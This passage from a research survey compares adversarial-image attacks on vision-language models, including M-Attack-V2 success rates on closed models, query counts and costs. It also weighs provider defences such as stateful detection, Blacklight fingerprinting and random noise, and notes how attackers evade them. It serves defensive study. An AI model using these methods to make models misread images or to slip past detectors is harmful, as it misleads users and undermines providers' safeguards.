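The same group's successor, M-Attack-V2, corrects a weakness in this procedure. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* shows that the gradients from two successive crops have a cosine of almost zero, even though the crops overlap. CLIP's transformer encoders cut an image into a fixed grid of patches, so a shift of a few pixels changes the contents of every patch. M-Attack-V2 therefore averages the gradients from K = 10 crops at each step. If σ² is the variance of a single crop's gradient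 and ρ the average correlation between the crops' errors, then

variance of the average ≤ σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) ρσ²

If the errors are uncorrelated, averaging ten crops cuts the variance to a tenth. Suppose the random part of a gradient had 40 times the squared length of the shared part. Gradients from two single crops would then have a cosine similarity of about 1/41, and two averages of ten crops would have a cosine similarity of 1/5. The group measured nearly zero for the old method and about 0.2 for the new one, which fits this account.

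M-Attack-V2 also aims at two extra photographs that resemble the target, and uses four CLIP encoders. Removing the averaging and the extra photographs lowered its success rate by 19 percentage points on GPT-6 Astra and by 26 on GPT-6 Luna, two of OpenAI's 2026 models.

### Does it help to share an encoder family?

Encoders with similar designs and training probably represent images in similar ways, so a pattern that makes one encoder represent a dog more like a cake may do the same in another. The group tested this on open encoders by computing images on one and measuring their similarity to the target on another. They tested images on DINOv2-Large, which belongs to a family of encoders that learn from images without captions. Images computed on two smaller DINOv2 encoders scored 0.38 and 0.51, while those computed on CLIP encoders scored only 0.09 to 0.21.

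Patch size also matters. On a CLIP encoder with 32-pixel patches, images computed on another CLIP encoder with the same patch size scored 0.49. Images computed on CLIP encoders with smaller patches scored 0.24 to 0.34, hardly better than the 0.21 to 0.25 for images computed on DINOv2.

The encoders of closed models are unknown, so the evidence for these models is indirect. On Claude 3.7, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 70% of the time with two 32-pixel CLIP encoders as surrogates, but only 5% to 16% of the time with three other pairs. On GPT-4o, the 32-pixel pair did worse than the others, at 79% compared with 91% to 96%. A low transfer rate may therefore mean only that the attacker picked the wrong surrogates. An output-only search avoids this problem because it gets all its information from the victim model.

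### Results on closed models

To score an attack, the group has the victim describe both the altered image and the target image. A language model then rates how similar the two descriptions are, and a rating above 0.3 counts as a success. The first version of *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, from February 2026, concentrated on GPT-5, Claude 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the current version adds newer models. With 100 image pairs and ε = 16/255, the success rates were:

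| Victim | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% |
| Claude 3.7, with extended reasoning | 35% | 67% |
| Claude 4.0 | 8% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% |

Newer models aren't consistently safer. OpenAI's models became much harder to attack between GPT-5 and GPT-6, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 is far easier to attack than Claude 4.0. The judge also changed, from GPT-4o for the older models to GPT-6.1 Sol for the newer ones, so part of the drop in success rate against OpenAI's models may come from stricter judging. Stricter judging can't explain the whole drop, because the new judge still counted nearly every attack on Claude, Gemini and Grok as successful. The cause could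 be the encoders, later training or how each service prepares images, and the published results don't separate these.

More reasoning before the answer gave little protection. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 96% to 100% of pairs against GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, and on 98% against o3, an OpenAI model that can zoom in on parts of a picture. In one published example, o3 inspected the suspicious area and still gave an answer close to the target.

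The GPT-6 figures are imprecise. Different parts of the paper report 60%, 68% and 69% on Astra, and 76%, 58% and 72% on Luna, for what appears to be the same setting. A repeat with 1,000 pairs is more reliable. In that test, M-Attack-V2 reached 53% on Astra, 52% on Sol and 61% on Luna, compared with 28%, 26% and 32% for M-Attack. M-Attack-V2 is clearly an improvement, but its headline rates are probably several points too high for Astra and Sol, and about fifteen points too high for Luna.

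The perturbation limit makes a large difference on the harder models. The first column below is M-Attack, and the others are M-Attack-V2:

| ε | GPT-4o | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 13% | 20% | 20% | 57% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 44% | 51% | 69% | 98% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 68% | 64% | 94% | 100% |

The group also asked people to pick out the altered images from a mixed set. At 16/255, participants flagged 42% of the altered images and 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255, they flagged 27% of the altered images and 7% of the clean ones. So a person looking for tampering will often spot it at the limit used for the main results, though these participants knew that some of the images were altered and most users would not.

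### What probabilities add

Multiple-choice questions are hard for an attacker who sees only text, because the reply stays "B" until the answer changes, even if the attack is getting closer. An attacker who also sees token probabilities can measure that progress.

*Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* exploits this on MedXpertQA, a set of medical exam questions. Zero-order optimisation means improving a quantity by measuring its value at trial points, without access to its gradient. The medical attack applies this method to next-token scores, the numbers a model uses to pick its next word or letter, whereas Zhao and colleagues applied it to the similarity of captions. The medical attack also favours smooth patterns over pixel-level noise, so it has far fewer directions to try.

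The attack targeted two sizes of MedGemma, Google's open medical model, with 4 and 27 billion parameters, and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL with 4 billion. It changed more than 40% of the answers that had been correct, on images that included X-rays, tissue samples and heart traces. It worked better when it could alter all three colour values of each pixel than when it could alter only brightness, a single value per pixel.

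The abstract gives neither the number of queries nor the perturbation limit, so the 40% can't be ranked against other attacks. It may also overstate how effective the search is. If an exam is hard for a model, many of its correct answers will score only slightly above the next option, and random noise would flip some of those. The paper concludes that hiding a model's weights isn't enough to protect it in a clinic. That follows for any service that returns scores, but this particular method wouldn't work against a service that returns only the chosen letter.

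Zhang, Ding and colleagues attacked GPT-4o mini with two kinds of search, one guided by token probabilities and the other by the model's own comparisons. The search that used token probabilities succeeded on far more photographs.

### Refining a transferred image with the victim's replies

An attacker can combine transfer and feedback by computing an image on surrogates, sending it to the victim and using the replies to improve it. Zhao and colleagues did this with caption similarity in 2023, and it helped most on the models where transfer alone had little effect. In the comparison attack of Zhang, Ding and colleagues, feedback led to success on between none and half of the photographs where transfer had failed, with the best result on Claude Opus 4.

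This is what one would expect if feedback makes up for badly matched surrogates. When the surrogates resemble the victim, their gradients already account for most of the attack's success, but when they differ, the attacker can learn about the difference only from the victim's replies.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to image-text matching models in 2024. Their attack makes the surrogate's vectors for a matching image and caption less similar, makes those for mismatched pairs more similar, and uses the victim model's feedback to refine the result. That feedback is a ranking of captions or images rather than free text, so the method might not work on a chat assistant.

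M-Attack-V2 uses no feedback. The images it produced that failed against GPT-6 Astra would be natural starting points for a hybrid attack, particularly if the model's replies to them already mention part of the target.

### Which results can be compared?

The attacks differ in nearly every respect that affects a success rate:

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Victims | Perturbation limit | Queries per image before the final test | What counts as success |
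|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | Three CLIP encoders | Closed models up to 2025 | 16/255 | None | Judge rates the description's similarity to the target's above 0.3 |
| M-Attack-V2 | Four CLIP encoders | Closed models up to 2026, two open models | 16/255 | None | The same, with a newer judge for newer models |
| Zero-order attack on medical answers | Next-token scores | MedGemma, Qwen3-VL | Not in the abstract | Not in the abstract | A correct multiple-choice answer changes |
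| Zhao and colleagues, transfer then queries | Surrogate, replies, text encoder | Six open models | 8/255 | About 808 | No threshold; average similarity to the target text |
| Zhang, Ding and colleagues, transfer then comparisons | CLIP encoders, replies | Five open and five closed models | 32/255 | Up to 1,000 | "Is there a dog?" changes from yes to no |
| Zhang, Ding and colleagues, comparisons alone | Replies | The same ten models | 32/255 | Up to 1,000 | The same |
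| HardPatch | Replies, text encoder | Open models, GPT-4V, Claude 3.5 | 16/255 in at most four of 49 tiles | 100 to 300 claimed, over 20,000 by its settings | Similarity to the target text above 0.8 |
| *B-AVIBench* searches | Replies, correct answer | Fourteen open models | None | Up to 1,500 | Task score falls to zero |

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how success is defined. Li and colleagues also gave each target image a few keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and counted how many appeared in the victim's description. On GPT-4o, M-Attack succeeded on 95% of images by the judge's rating. At least one keyword appeared for 82% of images, more than half of the keywords for 54%, and all of them for 13%. So at least 13 of the 100 images passed the judge without any keyword from the target. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 97% of images by the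 judge's rating, but all the keywords appeared for 48%.

A yes-or-no question about an object can give a different result from a similarity rating. Suppose an attack tries to make the victim describe a photograph of a dog as a child eating cake, and the victim describes it as "a dog beside a birthday cake". A judge might well rate that description's similarity to the target above 0.3, but the attack fails the yes-or-no test because the answer to "Is there a dog?" is still yes. If the description is only "a blurry abstract shape", the attack succeeds as an untargeted attack, because the dog is gone, but fails as a targeted one. When three earlier transfer attacks failed on Gemini 2.0, between 45% and 76% of its descriptions were vague in this way.

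On medical images, reported results for the same attack differ widely between studies. *When Background Matters* (2026) gives M-Attack a score of 0.31 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the paper's own measure, MTR. In the M-Attack group's test on chest X-rays, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Both tests used medical images, so the gap probably comes mostly from differences in the attack's goal and in how each study scored the replies.

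In the fairest available test, by Zhang, Ding and colleagues, transfer alone did better than the comparison search on nine of the ten models. M-Attack's results support the same conclusion. It allows changes only half as large, and the victim model has to describe the target unprompted, which is harder than answering no to a question about a dog, even when a lenient judge scores the description.

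No such check exists for the closed models of 2026. The newest closed models in the table's output-only rows are GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, so there is no output-only result to compare with M-Attack-V2's 53% on GPT-6 Astra. Running an output-only search on the same image pairs, with the same judge, would provide one. At 1,000 queries per image, the 100-pair version would take 100,000 queries for each model.

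## How many queries do the attacks need, and can a provider notice or hinder them?

An output-only attack usually sends the provider hundreds or thousands of near-copies of one picture. Sending them requires time and money, and the provider can look for the pattern of similar queries. A pure transfer attack sends only the finished image, so it produces no such pattern.

### Counting queries fairly

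A fair query count covers every input sent to the victim model, including those used to find a starting image. DPAttack computes its starting pattern without queries, so leaving this stage out would favour attacks that need queries for it.

Failed attacks usually matter more. Suppose a share p of attacks succeeds after an average of s queries, and each failure uses the whole budget b. Then

queries per success = s + b(1 − p)/p

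With a budget of 1,000 queries per photograph, the comparison search of Zhang, Ding and colleagues succeeded on 8 of 57 photographs against Claude Sonnet 3.7. If each of the 49 failures used the full budget, they would add more than 6,100 queries per success. The paper reports averages of 5 to 450 queries for its attacks, including attacks on text, but these averages seem to leave out failures. Even on GPT-4o mini, the easiest target for comparisons alone, 28 failures at full budget would alone bring the average to 491 queries per photograph.

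The query total should also include repeats. Sending every query three times and taking the majority answer triples the total, and checking the finished image ten times adds ten queries. A comparison sends two images in one query, which may cost twice as much. Papers should publish enough detail for readers to check the total, since HardPatch's settings imply over 20,000 queries per image while its paper claims 100 to 300.

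### What the queries cost

One *B-AVIBench* attack could send 3,825,000 queries to a single model, at 1,500 queries for each of 2,550 items. The actual number would be lower because the attack stops on an item after 100 queries if noise alone can't make the model fail. This happens in about half of cases, which brings the total to roughly 2 million, or less if the researchers skipped items the model had already answered wrongly.

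Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, give the price of Google's Cloud Vision service at the time as $1.50 per 1,000 queries, with a limit of 1,800 queries a minute per user. At those rates, the attacks would cost:

| Attack | Queries | Cost | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, one image | 808 | $1.21 | 27 seconds |
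| Comparison search, one image | 1,000 | $1.50 | 33 seconds |
| *B-AVIBench*, one item | 1,500 | $2.25 | 50 seconds |
| HardPatch, one tile at its stated settings | 20,000 | $30 | 11 minutes |
| Boundary Attack until it converges, one image | 1,200,000 | $1,800 | 11 hours |
| *B-AVIBench*, all items at the full budget | 3,825,000 | $5,738 | 35 hours |

Services that sell vision-language models usually charge by the token, a word or word fragment. If an image and a short question come to 600 tokens and the provider charges $2 per million tokens, a thousand queries cost $1.20, plus the price of the replies. These figures are made up, but they show why price alone is unlikely to stop an attack on one valuable image. Price is a much bigger obstacle for researchers who want to test thousands of images on several closed models.

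If each query in a search depends on the previous reply, the attacker also has to wait for the model between queries. At two seconds per reply, 1,500 queries take 50 minutes. HopSkipJump can send all the probes for one gradient estimate at once, so it spends less time waiting.

### Detecting a series of near-copies

A stateful defence keeps a record of past queries and looks for suspicious similarities between them. Chen, Carlini and Wagner built an early version for image classifiers:

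1. A small neural network turns each image into 256 numbers. Its training teaches it to give similar numbers to an image and to a slightly rotated or brightened copy.
2. For each new query, the provider finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the provider flags the query, clears the account's history and cancels the account.

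The researchers tested this defence on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, using targeted attacks. The Boundary Attack succeeded every time, but it took an average of 14,720 queries and triggered 288 flags. NES, an attack that estimates gradients from many nearby queries, took 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 flags. Both averages come to 51 queries per flag, which is the fastest detection possible when the detector needs 50 earlier images for comparison. An attacker could still find an adversarial image, but needed nearly 300 accounts to find one with the Boundary Attack.

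The threshold would flag 0.1% of the training images if they arrived in random order as ordinary queries. At that rate, a customer who sent 1,000 unrelated images would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag, and one flag is enough to lose the account. The risk would be lower with a short history, because there would be fewer earlier images to match by accident. Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

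Storage costs little. At 16 bits per number, each image takes up 512 bytes. A user who sent 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours would fill 5.5 gigabytes, which cost about $0.14 a month to store at 2019 prices.

### Blacklight: matching fingerprints across accounts

Cancelling accounts is a weak response to an attacker who has hundreds of them. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, therefore compare queries from all accounts and reject each suspicious one:

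1. Blacklight rounds the pixel values coarsely, in steps of 50 out of 255, so that very small changes usually disappear.
2. It writes the values out in one long row and takes every run of 50 neighbouring values. A one-way function with a secret ingredient turns each run into a number called a hash.
3. It keeps the 50 largest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
4. If more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of any earlier image, Blacklight rejects the query.

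A 224 × 224 colour image contains 150,479 such runs. Changing one square 50 pixels wide, as the comparison search does at the start, affects at most 9,950 of them, or 6.6%, so the old and new images should share about 46 of their 50 hashes. Two different photographs would normally share almost none.

Li, Shan and colleagues ran five targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier, with 50 photographs for each. ECO, like one version of NES, reads the model's scores, while the other attacks see only labels:

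| Attack | Median queries needed without Blacklight | Average queries before the first flag | Share of attack queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECO | 3,066 | 2 | 99.9% |
| NES with scores | 10,213 | 3 | 97.6% |
| HopSkipJump | 12,625 | 7 | 98.3% |
| Boundary Attack | 69,509 | 48 | 94.9% |
| NES with labels only | Over 100,000 | 6 | 95.2% |

When Blacklight rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. False alarms stayed below 0.1%. A million fingerprints need about 2 gigabytes of storage, and the provider can delete them every day or two.

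The paper also compares Blacklight with the earlier detector on CIFAR-10. The earlier detector flagged less than 2% of attack queries, and 78% to 100% of attacks still succeeded. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the earlier detector needs 50 images before it can flag a query and then clears its history, so it can never flag more than one query in 51. It was meant to stop attacks through account cancellation, not by blocking every query. The low detection rate still matters if attackers can replace accounts cheaply.

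### Would it work for a vision-language model?

Blacklight's low false-alarm rate was measured on collections of mostly unrelated images, but users of vision-language models often send the same image, or nearly the same one, more than once. They ask several questions about one document, crop a photograph to show a detail, or retake it because it was blurred. Some chat applications resend the picture with every new message, and a security camera can produce thousands of almost identical frames. A provider that rejected every near-copy would block much of this use.

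The provider could look for longer runs of near-copies, or ignore exact copies within one conversation. Ignoring exact copies would miss many attacks that edit only the question, because they can send the same image every time. The comparison search would be easier to notice, since its current best image reappears in every query until the model picks a new one.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks stateful defenses can detect at a given false-alarm rate. Blacklight shows this trade-off on CIFAR-10, where lowering the required match from more than 25 hashes to more than 15 raised the false-alarm rate from 0.0% to 0.74%. At that rate, about one legitimate query in 135 is falsely flagged, which regular customers would notice.

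Later attacks have evaded stateful detectors, and Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected none of their DPAttack runs.

Recent detectors for vision-language models look for jailbreaks and planted instructions rather than images altered to cause wrong answers. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) examine the model's internal values for signs of either before the model starts its reply. They tested this on three small open models. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also concerns jailbreaks, and its tests include images perturbed with the help of gradients. A photograph altered so that the model mistakes a dog for a fish contains no forbidden request, so success on these tests is weak evidence that a detector would catch output-only attacks that only cause wrong answers.

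### Adding noise to every query

A provider can also make replies less useful to attackers without identifying them. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) add fresh random noise to every image before the model processes it. The attacker then can't tell whether a reply changed because of the perturbation or because of the noise.

Suppose a new square lowers the score for "dog" from 0.90 to 0.89, and the provider's noise typically shifts each score by 0.02. The attacker compares two noisy scores, so noise typically shifts their difference by about 0.028. If the noise follows a bell curve, the attacker will wrongly conclude about 36% of the time that the square didn't lower the score.

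What matters is the size of the provider's noise, ν, relative to the attacker's trial step, μ. Qin and colleagues prove that the chance of misjudging a step is at most

2Lν√d / |h|

where L is the fastest rate at which the score can change with the image, d is the number of pixel values and h is the true change in the score. The bound rises with the noise and falls as the step's true effect grows. However, an upper limit doesn't guarantee that the defence confuses anyone, so the argument for it rests mainly on experiments.

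On ResNet-50, with ε = 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries, the results in per cent were:

| Defence | Accuracy on normal images | Square Attack failures | NES failures | Bandit failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Random noise, ν = 0.02 | 73.0 | 10 | 25 | 54 |
| Stronger noise, after training on noisy images | 71.2 | 15 | 42 | 60 |
| Adversarial training | 61.6 | 16 | 72 | 42 |
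| Adversarial training and stronger noise | 58.2 | 39 | 86 | 81 |

Bandit, like NES, estimates gradients. In adversarial training, a model learns from adversarial examples paired with the right answers. The researchers adapted the attacks to the defences and let the attacker average repeated replies, which makes the results more credible.

Random noise alone lowers accuracy by just 1.9 percentage points, but it stops only a tenth of Square Attacks. It may also do little against the comparison search, which makes the same kind of change to the image. At ε = 32/255, the squares are much stronger than noise of 0.02 (about 5/255), so the model might still identify which image hides more of the dog.

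The provider's noise should hinder HopSkipJump far more. With its published settings, HopSkipJump can change a typical pixel value by less than a millionth, so the noise would be tens of thousands of times larger. Zhao and colleagues use probes of about 8/255, somewhat larger than the noise. These predictions for attacks that see only labels or text still need testing, because all of the attacks in the table use scores.

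Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, had already reported that small noise neutralised most of eight attacks with almost no loss of accuracy. Qin and colleagues argue that this result overestimates the protection, because an attacker can respond with larger steps. In one of their tests, NES almost never failed when its steps were as large as the defender's noise. However, larger steps also make the gradient estimate less accurate.

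Average query counts can be misleading here too. Against SimBA, another score-based attack, the noise raised the failure rate from 28% to 61%, but the average for successful attacks fell from 1,235 queries to 825. If each failure used all 10,000 queries, the average number of queries per success, including those spent on failures, rose from about 5,100 to 16,600.

A modern vision-language model might tolerate more noise than ResNet-50. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, noise of 0.10 did not lower the accuracy of a model built on GLM-5.3. That tolerance doesn't make the defence stronger, because noise that barely affects the model's replies may also barely affect the attacker's search, except close to a decision boundary.

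### How the other defences compare

A provider could combine any of the defences below. The third column lists their drawbacks for customers. Some of these are only likely, because the studies didn't measure them on vision-language models.

| Defence | Evidence against query attacks | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating, smoothing or compressing images | Tests of finished HardPatch images on vision-language models | Possible loss of small text and fine detail |
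| Random noise | Tests on image classifiers | 1.9 points of accuracy on ResNet-50 at ν = 0.02 |
| Stateful detection | Tests on image classifiers | False alarms and stored records of their images |
| Rate limits | A proposal, with simple arithmetic | Delays for anyone with many images |
| Refusing to compare similar images | A proposal by Zhang, Ding and colleagues | Loss of a useful function |
| Adversarial training of the image encoder | Tests on image classifiers | 13.3 points of accuracy on ResNet-50 |

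Ai and colleagues seem to be the only researchers who have tested any of these defences against an output-only attack on vision-language models. Their image processing weakened HardPatch only modestly, but they applied it to finished adversarial images, whereas a provider would process every query, including those sent during the search. Random rotation could then make identical queries produce different replies. Fixed compression would add no randomness, and the attacker could optimise an image that survives it. The published results don't measure how much either would slow the search.

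*Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) tests random processing during the attacker's search, though only on vision transformers used as classifiers. It covers random resizing and padding, and a method that randomly drops some of the patches into which the model divides an image. Combining the types of randomness gave only about the average of their individual protection. On a vision-language model, dropping patches could remove details a customer needs, such as a number they want the model to read.

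A rate limit has to be very strict to hinder an attack. Google's 2019 limit would have allowed a 1,500-query attack to finish in under a minute. A limit of 100 images a day would stretch the attack to 15 days, but an attacker with 15 accounts could still finish in a day. The same limit would make an honest customer wait 15 days to process 1,500 receipts.

Refusing to compare near-identical images affects only attacks that ask for comparisons, not HardPatch or the searches in *B-AVIBench*, which send one image at a time. Zhang, Ding and colleagues also warn that such restrictions could harm legitimate uses.

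Unlike the other defences, adversarial training tries to make the model itself harder to fool, including by images computed on a surrogate. Chen, Carlini and Wagner tested a version that trains on adversarial examples computed on several other models. It reduced the success rate of one simple transfer attack on CIFAR-10 from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the error rate on unaltered images from 7.8% to 14.6%. On the trained model, the attack therefore apparently added no errors overall.

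The same model offered little protection against the Boundary Attack, an adaptive search that still succeeded on 95% of images. The attack took about 20,000 queries on average and triggered 391 flags, so the detector could still detect attacks that the training failed to stop. For a vision-language model, the provider would train the image encoder to produce nearly the same vectors for an altered photograph as for the original. None of the output-only studies described here compares a vision-language model with and without such training, so it isn't clear how much this would help.
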